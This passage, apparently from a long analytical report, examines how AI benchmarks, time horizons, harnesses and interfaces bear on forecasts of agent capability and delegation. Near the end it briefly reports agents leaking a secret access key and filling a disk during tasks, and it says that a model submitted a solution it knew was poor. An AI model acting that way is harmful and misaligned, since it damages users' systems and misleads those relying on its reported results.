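Kwa and colleagues had tested part of the first objection. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task is novel or takes place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones that took people equally long, but their performance rose at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. This supports the slope of the trend up to 2025 and undermines its estimates of how long a task models can complete. But even the messiest of METR's tasks were scored automatically, so the test could not cover work that software cannot score.

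In a small experiment with METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers did. Models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer with little background.

The choice of people can thus change a horizon by about a factor of ten. Kwa and colleagues argue that the trend matters even if the absolute measurements are that far off. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which would delay a milestone by almost two years if horizons double every 207 days, or by about a year if they double every 3.6 months. If the error is the same for short and long tasks, it would shift the trend line without changing its slope.

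That condition is hard to check for the longest tasks. In version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Measuring them is expensive, since three people attempting a 40-hour task use 120 hours of skilled work. If the estimates for long tasks are too high, recent models look better than they are and the trend looks too steep. Witkin's complaint about the sample is therefore strongest for the longest tasks, at the end of the trend line that forecasters extend.

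### The November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, responds to some of these problems. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article published the same day. It reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, and that the exponential trend continued.

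Hamza Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold a year. The doubling time, about 110 days, is between the 89 days METR had measured for models since 2024 and the 131 days for models since 2023.

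The new figure agrees fairly well with the old series. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra came out seven months later with a 40-hour horizon. That increase is 1.7 doublings, or about four months per doubling. The comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. If the trend continued from GPT-6 Astra at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a horizon of one working month around April 2027.

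Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement, which METR included because automating AI research would depend on such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

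A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Models may therefore keep improving quickly on the tasks used to measure the main trend but more slowly on the others.

Nobody can yet draw a second trend line for judgement, because the count of zero useful designs is a single result at one date, and a logarithmic chart cannot show zero. The researchers' verdicts are also harder to reproduce than an automated score, because another group might have found some of the designs useful. The update is therefore good evidence that a gap exists, but it gives almost no evidence of how quickly the gap is closing.

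### Converting index points into hours

As a rule of thumb, five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A model that scores 15 points higher than another would then have an 80% horizon eight times as long, and a year's growth of 14 points would lengthen the horizon about sevenfold.

A fixed conversion rate between the two scales is plausible because both are in effect logarithmic. But when any two quantities rise in straight lines over the same years, their increases have a constant ratio, even if neither drives the other. The rule could hold for every model so far and fail as soon as either trend changes slope.

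Small errors in the index also become large errors in hours. The interval around Epoch AI's forecast for January 2027 is ten points wide, or two doublings, so the implied horizon could vary by a factor of four even if the rule were exact. Another 20 points would lengthen the horizon 32-fold if a doubling takes four points, but only tenfold if it takes six. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would match an index gain of 14 points a year if a doubling took about 4.2 points, assuming the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate.

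The choice of index can reverse the order of two models. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the overall index, which the rule converts into an 80% horizon about 30% longer. On the software part, which is closer to METR's tasks, Astra trails by three points, so its horizon comes out about a third shorter.

The 80% horizon is also hard to predict with the rule, because it depends on the slope of a model's curve. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% without a comparable gain at 80%, and a single index score cannot capture both. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which suggests that the 80% horizons of models up to late 2025 were mostly between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI within that range. Beyond 30 minutes, each doubling should take a larger gain, so a rule fitted to those models probably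 gives horizons that are too long for later ones. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons extrapolated from index scores greatly overstate how long a research task AI can complete inside AI companies.

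## How the software around a model changes what it can do

The capability index and the time horizon are usually quoted as properties of a model, but a better harness can raise an agent's score while the model stays the same.

### One game with two harnesses

A language model on its own receives text and returns text. It cannot press a key, run a program or get back the results of its answer. The software around the model, called a harness, lets it do these things and determines how much information from earlier steps is available to it.

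The effect is easiest to see on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of interactive puzzles, because testers have run the same models on it with different harnesses. Each puzzle is a game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and a click, and has to work out the rules and the goal. Scoring on each level divides the number of actions a strong human tester needed by the number the model took, then squares the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit.

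A model with no software around it could respond to the first screen of a game by naming one move, but nothing would carry out that move. ARC Prize's original setup told the model to win the game, carried out the action at the end of each reply and sent back the next screen. The loop, the instruction and the rules about what the model could remember made this a minimal harness, although *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described it as testing without one.

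The memory rules mattered a great deal. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. ARC Prize's harness kept the model's visible replies but discarded its private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most about 42 screens. If the model worked out on its tenth move that clicking a certain cell rotates an arm, but didn't put this in its reply, it would have to work it out again on the eleventh. By the sixtieth move, the screen that revealed the rule would be gone.

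OpenAI's harness kept the model's private reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old history instead of deleting it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first. Its score across the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but it had not invented these two settings for the puzzles and also used them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

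Some harnesses also let a model run code. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in one called PRO-LONG, where the model wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and the patrols, and finally one to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Some other harnesses have this kind of check built in.

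### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on games that it does not release to the public, and published the results on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for GPT-6 Astra meant keeping its private reasoning between requests and compacting the conversation history. The model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

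| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest with the Standard harness. Extra compute does not explain the gain. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, and on the games the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. The differences within the right-hand column are probably noise, because ARC Prize runs each setting once.

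ARC Prize uses Astra's 62.7% for comparisons with other companies' models, since they were all tested with the same interface. It now publishes both that score and Astra's 99.9%, with labels. Many reports nevertheless compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake. The gain on the same harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

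However, the same interface may not be equally fair to every model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had run OpenAI's models through an older programming interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, some of the gap between the two companies' models that summer came from how they were tested.

Harnesses also differ in how well their gains carry over to new tasks. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that results from a harness built for particular tasks are weak evidence of general ability. The same caution applies to The Next Web's report that an Nvidia harness took Claude Opus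 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, because the article does not state whether the designers had seen the games.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR tested whether the choice of harness changed its time horizons and found almost no effect. It normally uses two general harnesses. In ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy before each action, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Many readers suspected that these harnesses were worse than Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that those companies had tuned for their own models.

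METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the companies' own harnesses with ones METR had already tested. It reports results on METR's full set of tasks for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, compared with ReAct, and for GPT-5 in Codex, compared with Triframe. Across many resamplings of the data, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

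The researcher also checked whether the test had been unfair to the companies' harnesses. Some correct answers had failed because of stray spaces, so METR re-scored them. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result. Other failures came from the way the models worked. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed its plan to the fourth and last step, realised that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR notes that people usually check in on these two agents as they work, whereas its tasks require the model to work alone.

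The study covers two models and cannot rule out a moderate effect. A version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might have done better, although the researcher doubts that it would have doubled the time horizon. Even a doubling would equal only about four months of progress at recent rates. METR's preliminary results suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so there may be no single best harness for comparing them.

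A LessWrong post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that much of the improvement programmers noticed between April and December 2025 came from the harnesses Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart missed it. The author later learned of METR's tests, admitted having overlooked them and found the result surprising. Both observations could be right, because a harness can make a model much easier to work with without lengthening the tasks it can finish alone.

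The choice of harness probably mattered less in METR's tests than on ARC-AGI-3 because of what each test compared. All four of METR's harnesses let the model act, see results and build on them over a long run. ARC Prize compared a harness that kept the model's reasoning with one that discarded it, on games where the model has to learn the rules as it goes. Adding something essential to a harness can therefore make an enormous difference, but further changes can matter much less once the basics are in place.

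### Harness gains measured in training compute

Percentage points on one benchmark do not convert into points on another, so researchers have looked for a common unit for such gains. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* and given some improvement scores as well as an unimproved model trained with *C*′, then

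compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ ÷ *C*.

In one example, a model solves mathematics problems and a second model checks its answers. The pair scored 52%, and a version trained with about 200 times as much compute scored 72%. Training the checker on each step of the reasoning, instead of only the final answer, added 8 points to the smaller version's score. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, that gain is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about eight.

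One review of published results covered more than a dozen techniques. Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, but some made the model much more expensive to run.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | about 9× on some mathematics tests | up to 10× |
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20× on facts, arithmetic and dates | unchanged |
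| LATS, a harness that searches through possible actions | over 10× on a programming test | about 80× |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26× on a mathematics test | about 200× |

The measure becomes unreliable when extra training compute barely raises the score, because a small improvement then looks equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. One estimate was 1.2 million, for a model fine-tuned on scientific papers that also took a majority vote among its answers. Davidson and colleagues considered some of their estimates implausibly high. The measure also has no meaning when a bare model cannot attempt the task, which is true of most work that agents do. For such tasks, they recommended comparing one agent harness with another.

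Time horizons allow a rough comparison between improving a harness and adding training compute. Based on Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how much a horizon lengthens with more training compute, a harness that doubled the horizon would have the same effect as using about 4.7 times the training compute, or nearly a year's growth in compute. But time horizons double every few months, because methods improve as well as compute, so a harness's compute equivalent is a poor guide to how many months of progress it provides.

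Davidson and colleagues correctly predicted that low-compute improvements to finished models would continue. Their individual estimates are less accurate for current models, partly because developers have since built the techniques into the models. ARC Prize traces how step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique applied to GPT-3 and was later built into o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Asking a reasoning model to think step by step is therefore unlikely to produce a ninefold gain. Post-training also takes far more compute now than the fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' examples, which typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

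### Aschenbrenner's claim about removing handicaps

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, included improvements to the software around models in a 2024 forecast of AI progress. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he added up progress from three sources: training compute, algorithmic efficiency and "unhobbling", his term for removing handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He argued that unhobbling had contributed about as much as the growth in compute and would turn chatbots into something more like a coworker by 2027.

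His evidence included METR's early tests of GPT-4. The base model completed 5% of the agent tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later training, tools and harnesses raised this to nearly 40%. On SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems by itself, while the coding agent Devin solved 14% to 23%.

He also listed the handicaps that remained, several of which have since gone. Models mostly answered without thinking first, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model a few months later. They could manage only short exchanges, but recent agents can finish software tasks that take a person about a week. They could not use a computer as a person does, but OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten a randomised challenge in a video game by operating the computer through Codex. Progress on the other two, long-term memory and knowledge of a particular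 user's work, is harder to judge. Compaction preserves what a model learned during one task, but that is different from remembering a company's habits from one month to the next.

Aschenbrenner's list of handicaps was a good guide to what developers would work on. His claim that removing them forms a steady trend has less support. He gave no measured rate and admitted that these gains are hard to put on the same scale as compute. His examples also mix changes to the harness with further training, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency may already include some of the gains from that training. Adding together the gains from compute, algorithmic efficiency and removing handicaps would then count some of the progress twice.

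A handicap can also be removed only once. After a harness stops discarding a model's reasoning, further gains have to come from removing other handicaps, which sometimes become visible only when models attempt longer tasks. Compaction, which summarizes earlier context to free up space, doesn't help on a task that fits within the model's context window. These gains are likely to come in uneven steps, so forecasters have little basis for extending them as a trend line.

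### Separating the model from the harness

Testers usually run a new model in the current harness without rerunning older models, so gains from the harness appear in the trend line as gains from the models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model in July 2026, the record at the time. Six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 32 points higher with the Standard harness and 70 points higher with the Provider Adapter. Using the second figure would more than double the apparent rate of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index can contain the same kind of error because it uses results from several testers.

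Time horizons are probably less affected by better harnesses. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, they doubled 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every 4.6 months. If better harnesses account for one of those doublings, improvements in the models alone doubled time horizons every 5.2 months. The difference would matter over several years, but it is smaller than the change METR gets from choosing a different starting date.

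The simplest way to compare models is to test all of them in one fixed harness. To measure the effect of the harness, testers can run one model in several harnesses, as OpenAI and METR did. The best design tests both old and new models in both old and new harnesses. Forecasters should then use the fixed-harness results to estimate how fast the models themselves are improving, and the best combination of model and harness available at each date to predict what users will be able to do.

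Testers also have to keep the amount of computing equal, because a harness that lets a model try again will often raise its score even if nothing else about it is better. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that rewrite their own harness as they work. It compares an agent that keeps playing with a fixed harness to agents that can change either their memory alone or their memory, tools and skills. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, letting the harness change clearly helped more than further attempts alone.

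Even a complete set of tests does not give a single split of the credit between model and harness, because a better model may get more out of the same harness. The split then depends on which is changed first, and neither order is more correct. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, and GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, a difference of 91 points. If the model changes first, it accounts for 55 points and the harness for 36. If the harness changes first, it accounts for 25 points and the model for 66, assuming GPT-5.6 Sol would gain the same 25 points on these games as it did on the public ones.

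Retesting old models also has limits. Some cannot use newer harnesses, just as the smallest models in Davidson and colleagues' examples had trouble learning to use tools. Outsiders also cannot test old models once developers withdraw them from sale.

The hardest problem is that the boundary between model and harness keeps changing. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available to them, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions they weren't trained for. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to be built into the models, as step-by-step reasoning was. It also acknowledges that a company may already be running tools behind its API, where testers cannot see them. In that case, even a test with the simplest harness measures the model together with its developer's added software.

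## Forecasting how people will use AI systems

People reach a model and its harness through an interface, which determines how much of the system's ability they can use. Forecasting how people will use AI requires a trend in interfaces or in users' behaviour, and both are harder to plot than a test score.

### From completing text to supervising agents

In *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen (2023) describes three successive ways of giving a computer work. In batch processing, which began around 1945, people specified a complete workflow in advance. Then, for about 60 years, they gave commands one at a time, first by typing and later by clicking. With systems like ChatGPT, people state the outcome they want and leave the steps to the computer.

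Nielsen's third category covers several interfaces that ask different things of the user:

| Interface | What the user provides | What the user checks |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | The beginning of a text, worded so that a likely continuation is useful | Every word |
| Chat | A request in prose, with any background the model lacks | The answer, before acting on it |
| Assistant inside an editor | The code or text around the cursor | Each suggestion |
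| Agent that operates a computer | A goal, access to files and accounts, and limits on what the agent may do | Risky actions and the final result |
| Group of agents working for hours | A list of jobs, a standard for finished work and rules for when to ask | Failures, and a sample of the results |

The rows are not in strict date order. GitHub Copilot brought suggestions into programmers' editors in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Copilot also fits Nielsen's description poorly, because the programmer doesn't state an outcome and the model infers one from the code.

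People can use chat with little training, but they have to write a good deal. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes Nielsen's estimate that half the population in rich countries would struggle to put requests into articulate prose. Agents need more than a clear request. In *Intent by Discovery* (2026), Nielsen gives the example of an AI asked to plan a trip to Chicago, which also needs information about the budget, which meetings cannot move, and whether it may buy tickets or only prepare options. With groups of agents, the user manages a queue. The software engineer Addy Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a progression from one agent, to several working separately, to an orchestrator that takes jobs from a backlog and involves a person only when something fails.

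Nielsen's scheme gives a forecaster very little to extrapolate. His three eras began around 1945, by the early 1960s and in the early 2020s, so there are only two intervals between them, the second about three times as long as the first. A forecaster instead has to measure how people use the interfaces.

### How long an agent works alone

The time an agent works before a person steps in is appealing to plot because it has a natural unit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the most useful series, which tracks the length of turns in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45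 minutes in early January 2026.

That is a doubling time of under four months, similar to that of time horizons. If that growth continued for a year, turns would last more than six hours by January 2027. But the figure fell from mid-January. Anthropic attributes the fall to the number of Claude Code users doubling between January and mid-February, and to people returning from holiday and swapping hobby projects for more limited work tasks.

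New users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if nobody changes how they work. Suppose they add as many turns as the existing users but no very long ones. One in 1,000 turns now exceeds the length that one in 500 used to exceed, so that shorter length becomes the new 99.9th percentile.

Product design also affects the measure. Turns get shorter when a model works faster or splits a job among helper agents, and longer when users attempt harder tasks. OpenAI says that in Codex, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and continue with work that does not depend on the answer. That feature should lengthen turns without making the model more capable. The series covers a few months of the most extreme uses of one company's product, and its rise and dip each have several possible causes.

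### Approvals and delegated work

Anthropic's data on approvals compares users by experience rather than by date. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving any actions about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for problems, so a falling approval rate does not necessarily mean less supervision.

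Turning this into a trend over time would require forecasting how many people will start using the product. Many new beginners could raise the overall approval rate even if each user approved less over time. Part of the difference may come from the default settings, which require approval until the user changes them.

Anthropic also classified about a million actions that customers' agents took through its programming interface. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude made these judgements and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so both figures are upper bounds. They also cover only one period, so they can't be used to estimate a trend.

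The weakest data are on the share of work that people delegate. The closest figures come from another Anthropic study, which covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Neither figure measures the share of work delegated, because the hours include time people spent directing the agent, and a project counts whether an agent wrote one line or all of it. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in the sample from Anthropic's programming interface, so a trend in delegation would largely describe programmers.

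### Operating a computer

Success at operating ordinary software is easier to measure because there is a benchmark for it. OSWorld, from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, gives an agent a task on a real desktop and checks the state of the machine afterwards. The lab released it in April 2024 and, according to its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), reissued it as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. The new version fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty, which made old and new scores hard to compare. The names also caused confusion, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a correction that changes every mention of "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified".

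Scores on the reissued version rose quickly. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, which compiles results from different testers, lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 66.3%. The trade magazine R&D World (2026) gives 85% for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% before the end of 2026. The best official score in August was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the lab's table.

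Some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the benchmark. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 attempts that OSWorld-Verified had scored as failures and judged 10 of them wrongly scored. In eight cases, the agent had found a valid solution that the scoring software rejected. The other two involved broken tasks, including one that asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine with no battery. The review did not look for failures wrongly scored as successes, so the net error is unknown.

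The tasks are also short. A typical one takes a person about two minutes. The benchmark's successor, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 tasks that take a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expenses claim. It reads the policy, matches receipts in an email account to bank records, finds the employee's details in an old report, and may have to revise the claim when a new email arrives. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks, the best result on *OSWorld 2.0*. A forecaster who extended the trend in the older scores would have expected computer use to be solved soon, when even the best model failed to complete most of the longer tasks.

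Less than three months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Computer use seemed at first to have improved by a factor of three and a half in one summer.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Score | 20.6% | 72.6% |
| What the score counts | Tasks completed in full | Partial credit for each task |
| Tasks | All 108 | The subset that works offline |
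| Version of the tasks | 24 June | 8 August |
| Who reported it | The benchmark's developers | OpenAI |

Partial credit depends on how many checkpoints the agent passes, and each task has about 27 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% in partial credit in the run where it scored 20.6%, so the change of scoring rule accounts for 34 of the 52 points between the two scores. The other 18 points combine any real progress with a change of tasks. The offline subset has 82 tasks, according to *RSIAgent* (2026), and may be slightly easier. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 65.7% in partial credit on that subset in OpenAI's test and 62.7% in the results on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, although the two tests may have differed in other ways.

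No formula converts partial credit into a full completion rate, because two agents with the same partial score could differ widely in how many tasks they finish. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints with a probability of 72.6%, independently of the others, it would complete about one task in 5,700. Real agents complete far more than that because they do some tasks perfectly and others badly.

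Even comparable scores leave little to extrapolate from. On the offline subset, with partial credit, OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but these are only two data points. Epoch AI charts full completion, using scores from the public leaderboard. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort twice, at 31.43% and 44.33%, and does not explain the difference. Neither percentage matches a whole number of completed tasks out of 108, so some tasks may have been left out of the count. The two entries differ by 13 points, more than the 11-point gain from Claude Opus 4.8 to the lower entry.

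Anthropic reports 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Steel.dev, a company that collects benchmark results, notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and grading.

Developers of newer benchmarks expect to keep replacing tasks. *OS-Omni* (2026) describes a computer-use benchmark that will be released in waves of 300 tasks, with each wave harder than the last and the version number printed beside every score. Clear labels prevent the OSWorld 2.0 mistake, but each wave starts a new trend line unless testers rerun older models on it.

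### Why compute is easier to extrapolate

Unlike compute, interface design has no agreed unit of measurement. Companies also commit to compute years in advance by building data centres, but they can change an interface setting, such as Claude Code's default approval setting, overnight with a software update.

Use can also change suddenly when permissions change. OpenAI turned GPT-6 Astra off by default for its enterprise customers, so a company could go from zero users to thousands on the day an administrator enabled it. OpenAI's safety checks can pause a task in ChatGPT until the user reviews it, and they stop the task altogether for software that uses the API. If OpenAI loosened those checks, agents would work alone for longer even with the same model.

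When a steadily falling price drops below what people are willing to pay, use can rise suddenly. Claude Opus 4.8's best run on OSWorld 2.0 cost about $72 per task attempted. It completed about one task in five, so each finished task cost roughly $350, or about $220 per hour of skilled work at the median task length, not counting the cost of checking the results. Few people would delegate office work at that price. According to Steel.dev, Simular, a company that helped develop the benchmark, reports completing 28% of the tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per finished task. If that figure holds up, delegation could have become worthwhile for some users within a few months, and no one could have seen this coming from a chart of past use.

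Programmers can run an agent's code and see whether it works. Anthropic suggests that trust in agents may take longer to develop in law, medicine and finance, where checking the work can require much of the expertise needed to do it. A trend among programmers is therefore weak evidence about when accountants or lawyers will delegate as much work to them.

The meaning of "operating a computer" is changing. In XLANG Lab's analysis, 78% of GPT-5.5's effort went to code, files and programming interfaces instead of the screens that people use. If later agents work the same way, fewer people may need software that shows them each click, and the next interface may look very different from current ones.

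### Do interfaces lag behind what models can do?

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". If so, how people use AI could change a great deal without any improvement in the models. Alternatively, people may supervise agents closely because agents are unreliable, in which case clumsy interfaces full of approvals and interruptions are a sensible response.

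Most of the gap in the most striking comparison between what AI systems can do and how people use them comes from what the two figures measure. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code lasted around 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable. The five hours are human working time, so an agent that worked five times as fast as a person would need about an hour. The estimate is also for a 50% success rate. At 80%, it was only 27 minutes, so a user who wanted that reliability had good reason not to leave the agent alone for long.

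Anthropic also points out that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. It argues that if their length depended only on capability, it should have jumped with each new model. But the chart shows a seven-day average, and people take time to learn what they can trust a new model to do, so a jump in capability could still produce a smooth rise in turn length.

Figures from Anthropic's own staff are more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that less supervision can go with better results. But the models improved over the same months, so the figures don't establish that the staff had been supervising too much. The success rate also depends on Claude's own judgment of which sessions succeeded.

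The best evidence for a lag is that experienced users approve everything automatically twice as often as beginners, even though both can choose from the same models. Capability alone cannot explain this difference. Some of it may be selection, though, since people who reach 750 sessions are probably those whose work suits the agent.

For long tasks in ordinary software, the evidence favours the reliability explanation. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. The agents could click and type well enough, but they lost track of the user's constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes. Some also did damage. One published a secret access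 key along with a software project, and another downloaded 372 MB of audio onto a machine with 398 MB free. Such agents are too unreliable to leave unsupervised for an afternoon, even with a good interface.

Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the software around it can separate the two explanations. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets models combine code, screenshots and the descriptions of buttons and fields that applications provide for screen readers. With this harness, Claude Opus 5 completed 35.2% of OSWorld 2.0, compared with 31.4% on the official leaderboard, at 20% lower cost. The gain is useful, but nearly two-thirds of the tasks remained unfinished. Larger gains are possible when the original software doesn't show the agent important information. *EnvOS* (2026) cites a test on 100 browser tasks with changing content, in which giving agents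 more information between steps added 17 to 48 points.

Both experiments changed what the agent could see and do, but not how a person gives it work or corrects it, so they test the harness more than the interface. Anthropic's data on interruptions give some idea of what a better interface could achieve. The most common reason Claude stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and the most common reason people interrupted was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). A screen that collected more of this information at the start could reduce both, even with the same model, but it would not help much with an agent that forgets a constraint it already has.

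Some of the gap in programming, then, probably comes from habits and product design. For office tasks that take hours, reliability was the tighter limit in mid-2026. A pause in model progress would help distinguish the two explanations. If habits and products are lagging, people would keep delegating longer and harder tasks as they gained experience and products improved. If reliability is the limit, delegation would level off soon after the models did. Researchers would need to follow the same users through the pause, because changes in the mix of users can shift the averages on their own.

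## Why a demonstration is not a product

Claude Opus 4.8 finished only a fifth of the long office tasks in OSWorld 2.0, but a video of those successes alone would make it look ready for the job. In a demonstration, the presenter chooses the tasks and conditions, and a single success proves only that the system can do the task at least once. A product has to be reliable on its users' own tasks, cheap and fast enough to be worth using, and safe when it fails, which usually means that someone notices the mistake before it does much damage.

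### How much a success proves

A system's reliability is the share of attempts that succeed across the tasks users bring. If a system succeeds on its only attempt, its reliability could still be as low as 5%, because a system with 5% reliability succeeds on its first attempt one time in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence level, *n* successes in a row imply a reliability of at least 0.05^(1/*n*).

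| Successes in a row | Lowest plausible reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

These limits apply only if the attempts are a random sample of users' tasks and nobody hides the failures. A presenter has little reason to meet either condition.

The presenter of a demonstration chooses which tasks to show, and even a weak system succeeds at some tasks. An agent that solves 14% of its problems, as Devin did on SWE-bench, has a 95% chance of solving at least one of twenty chosen at random.

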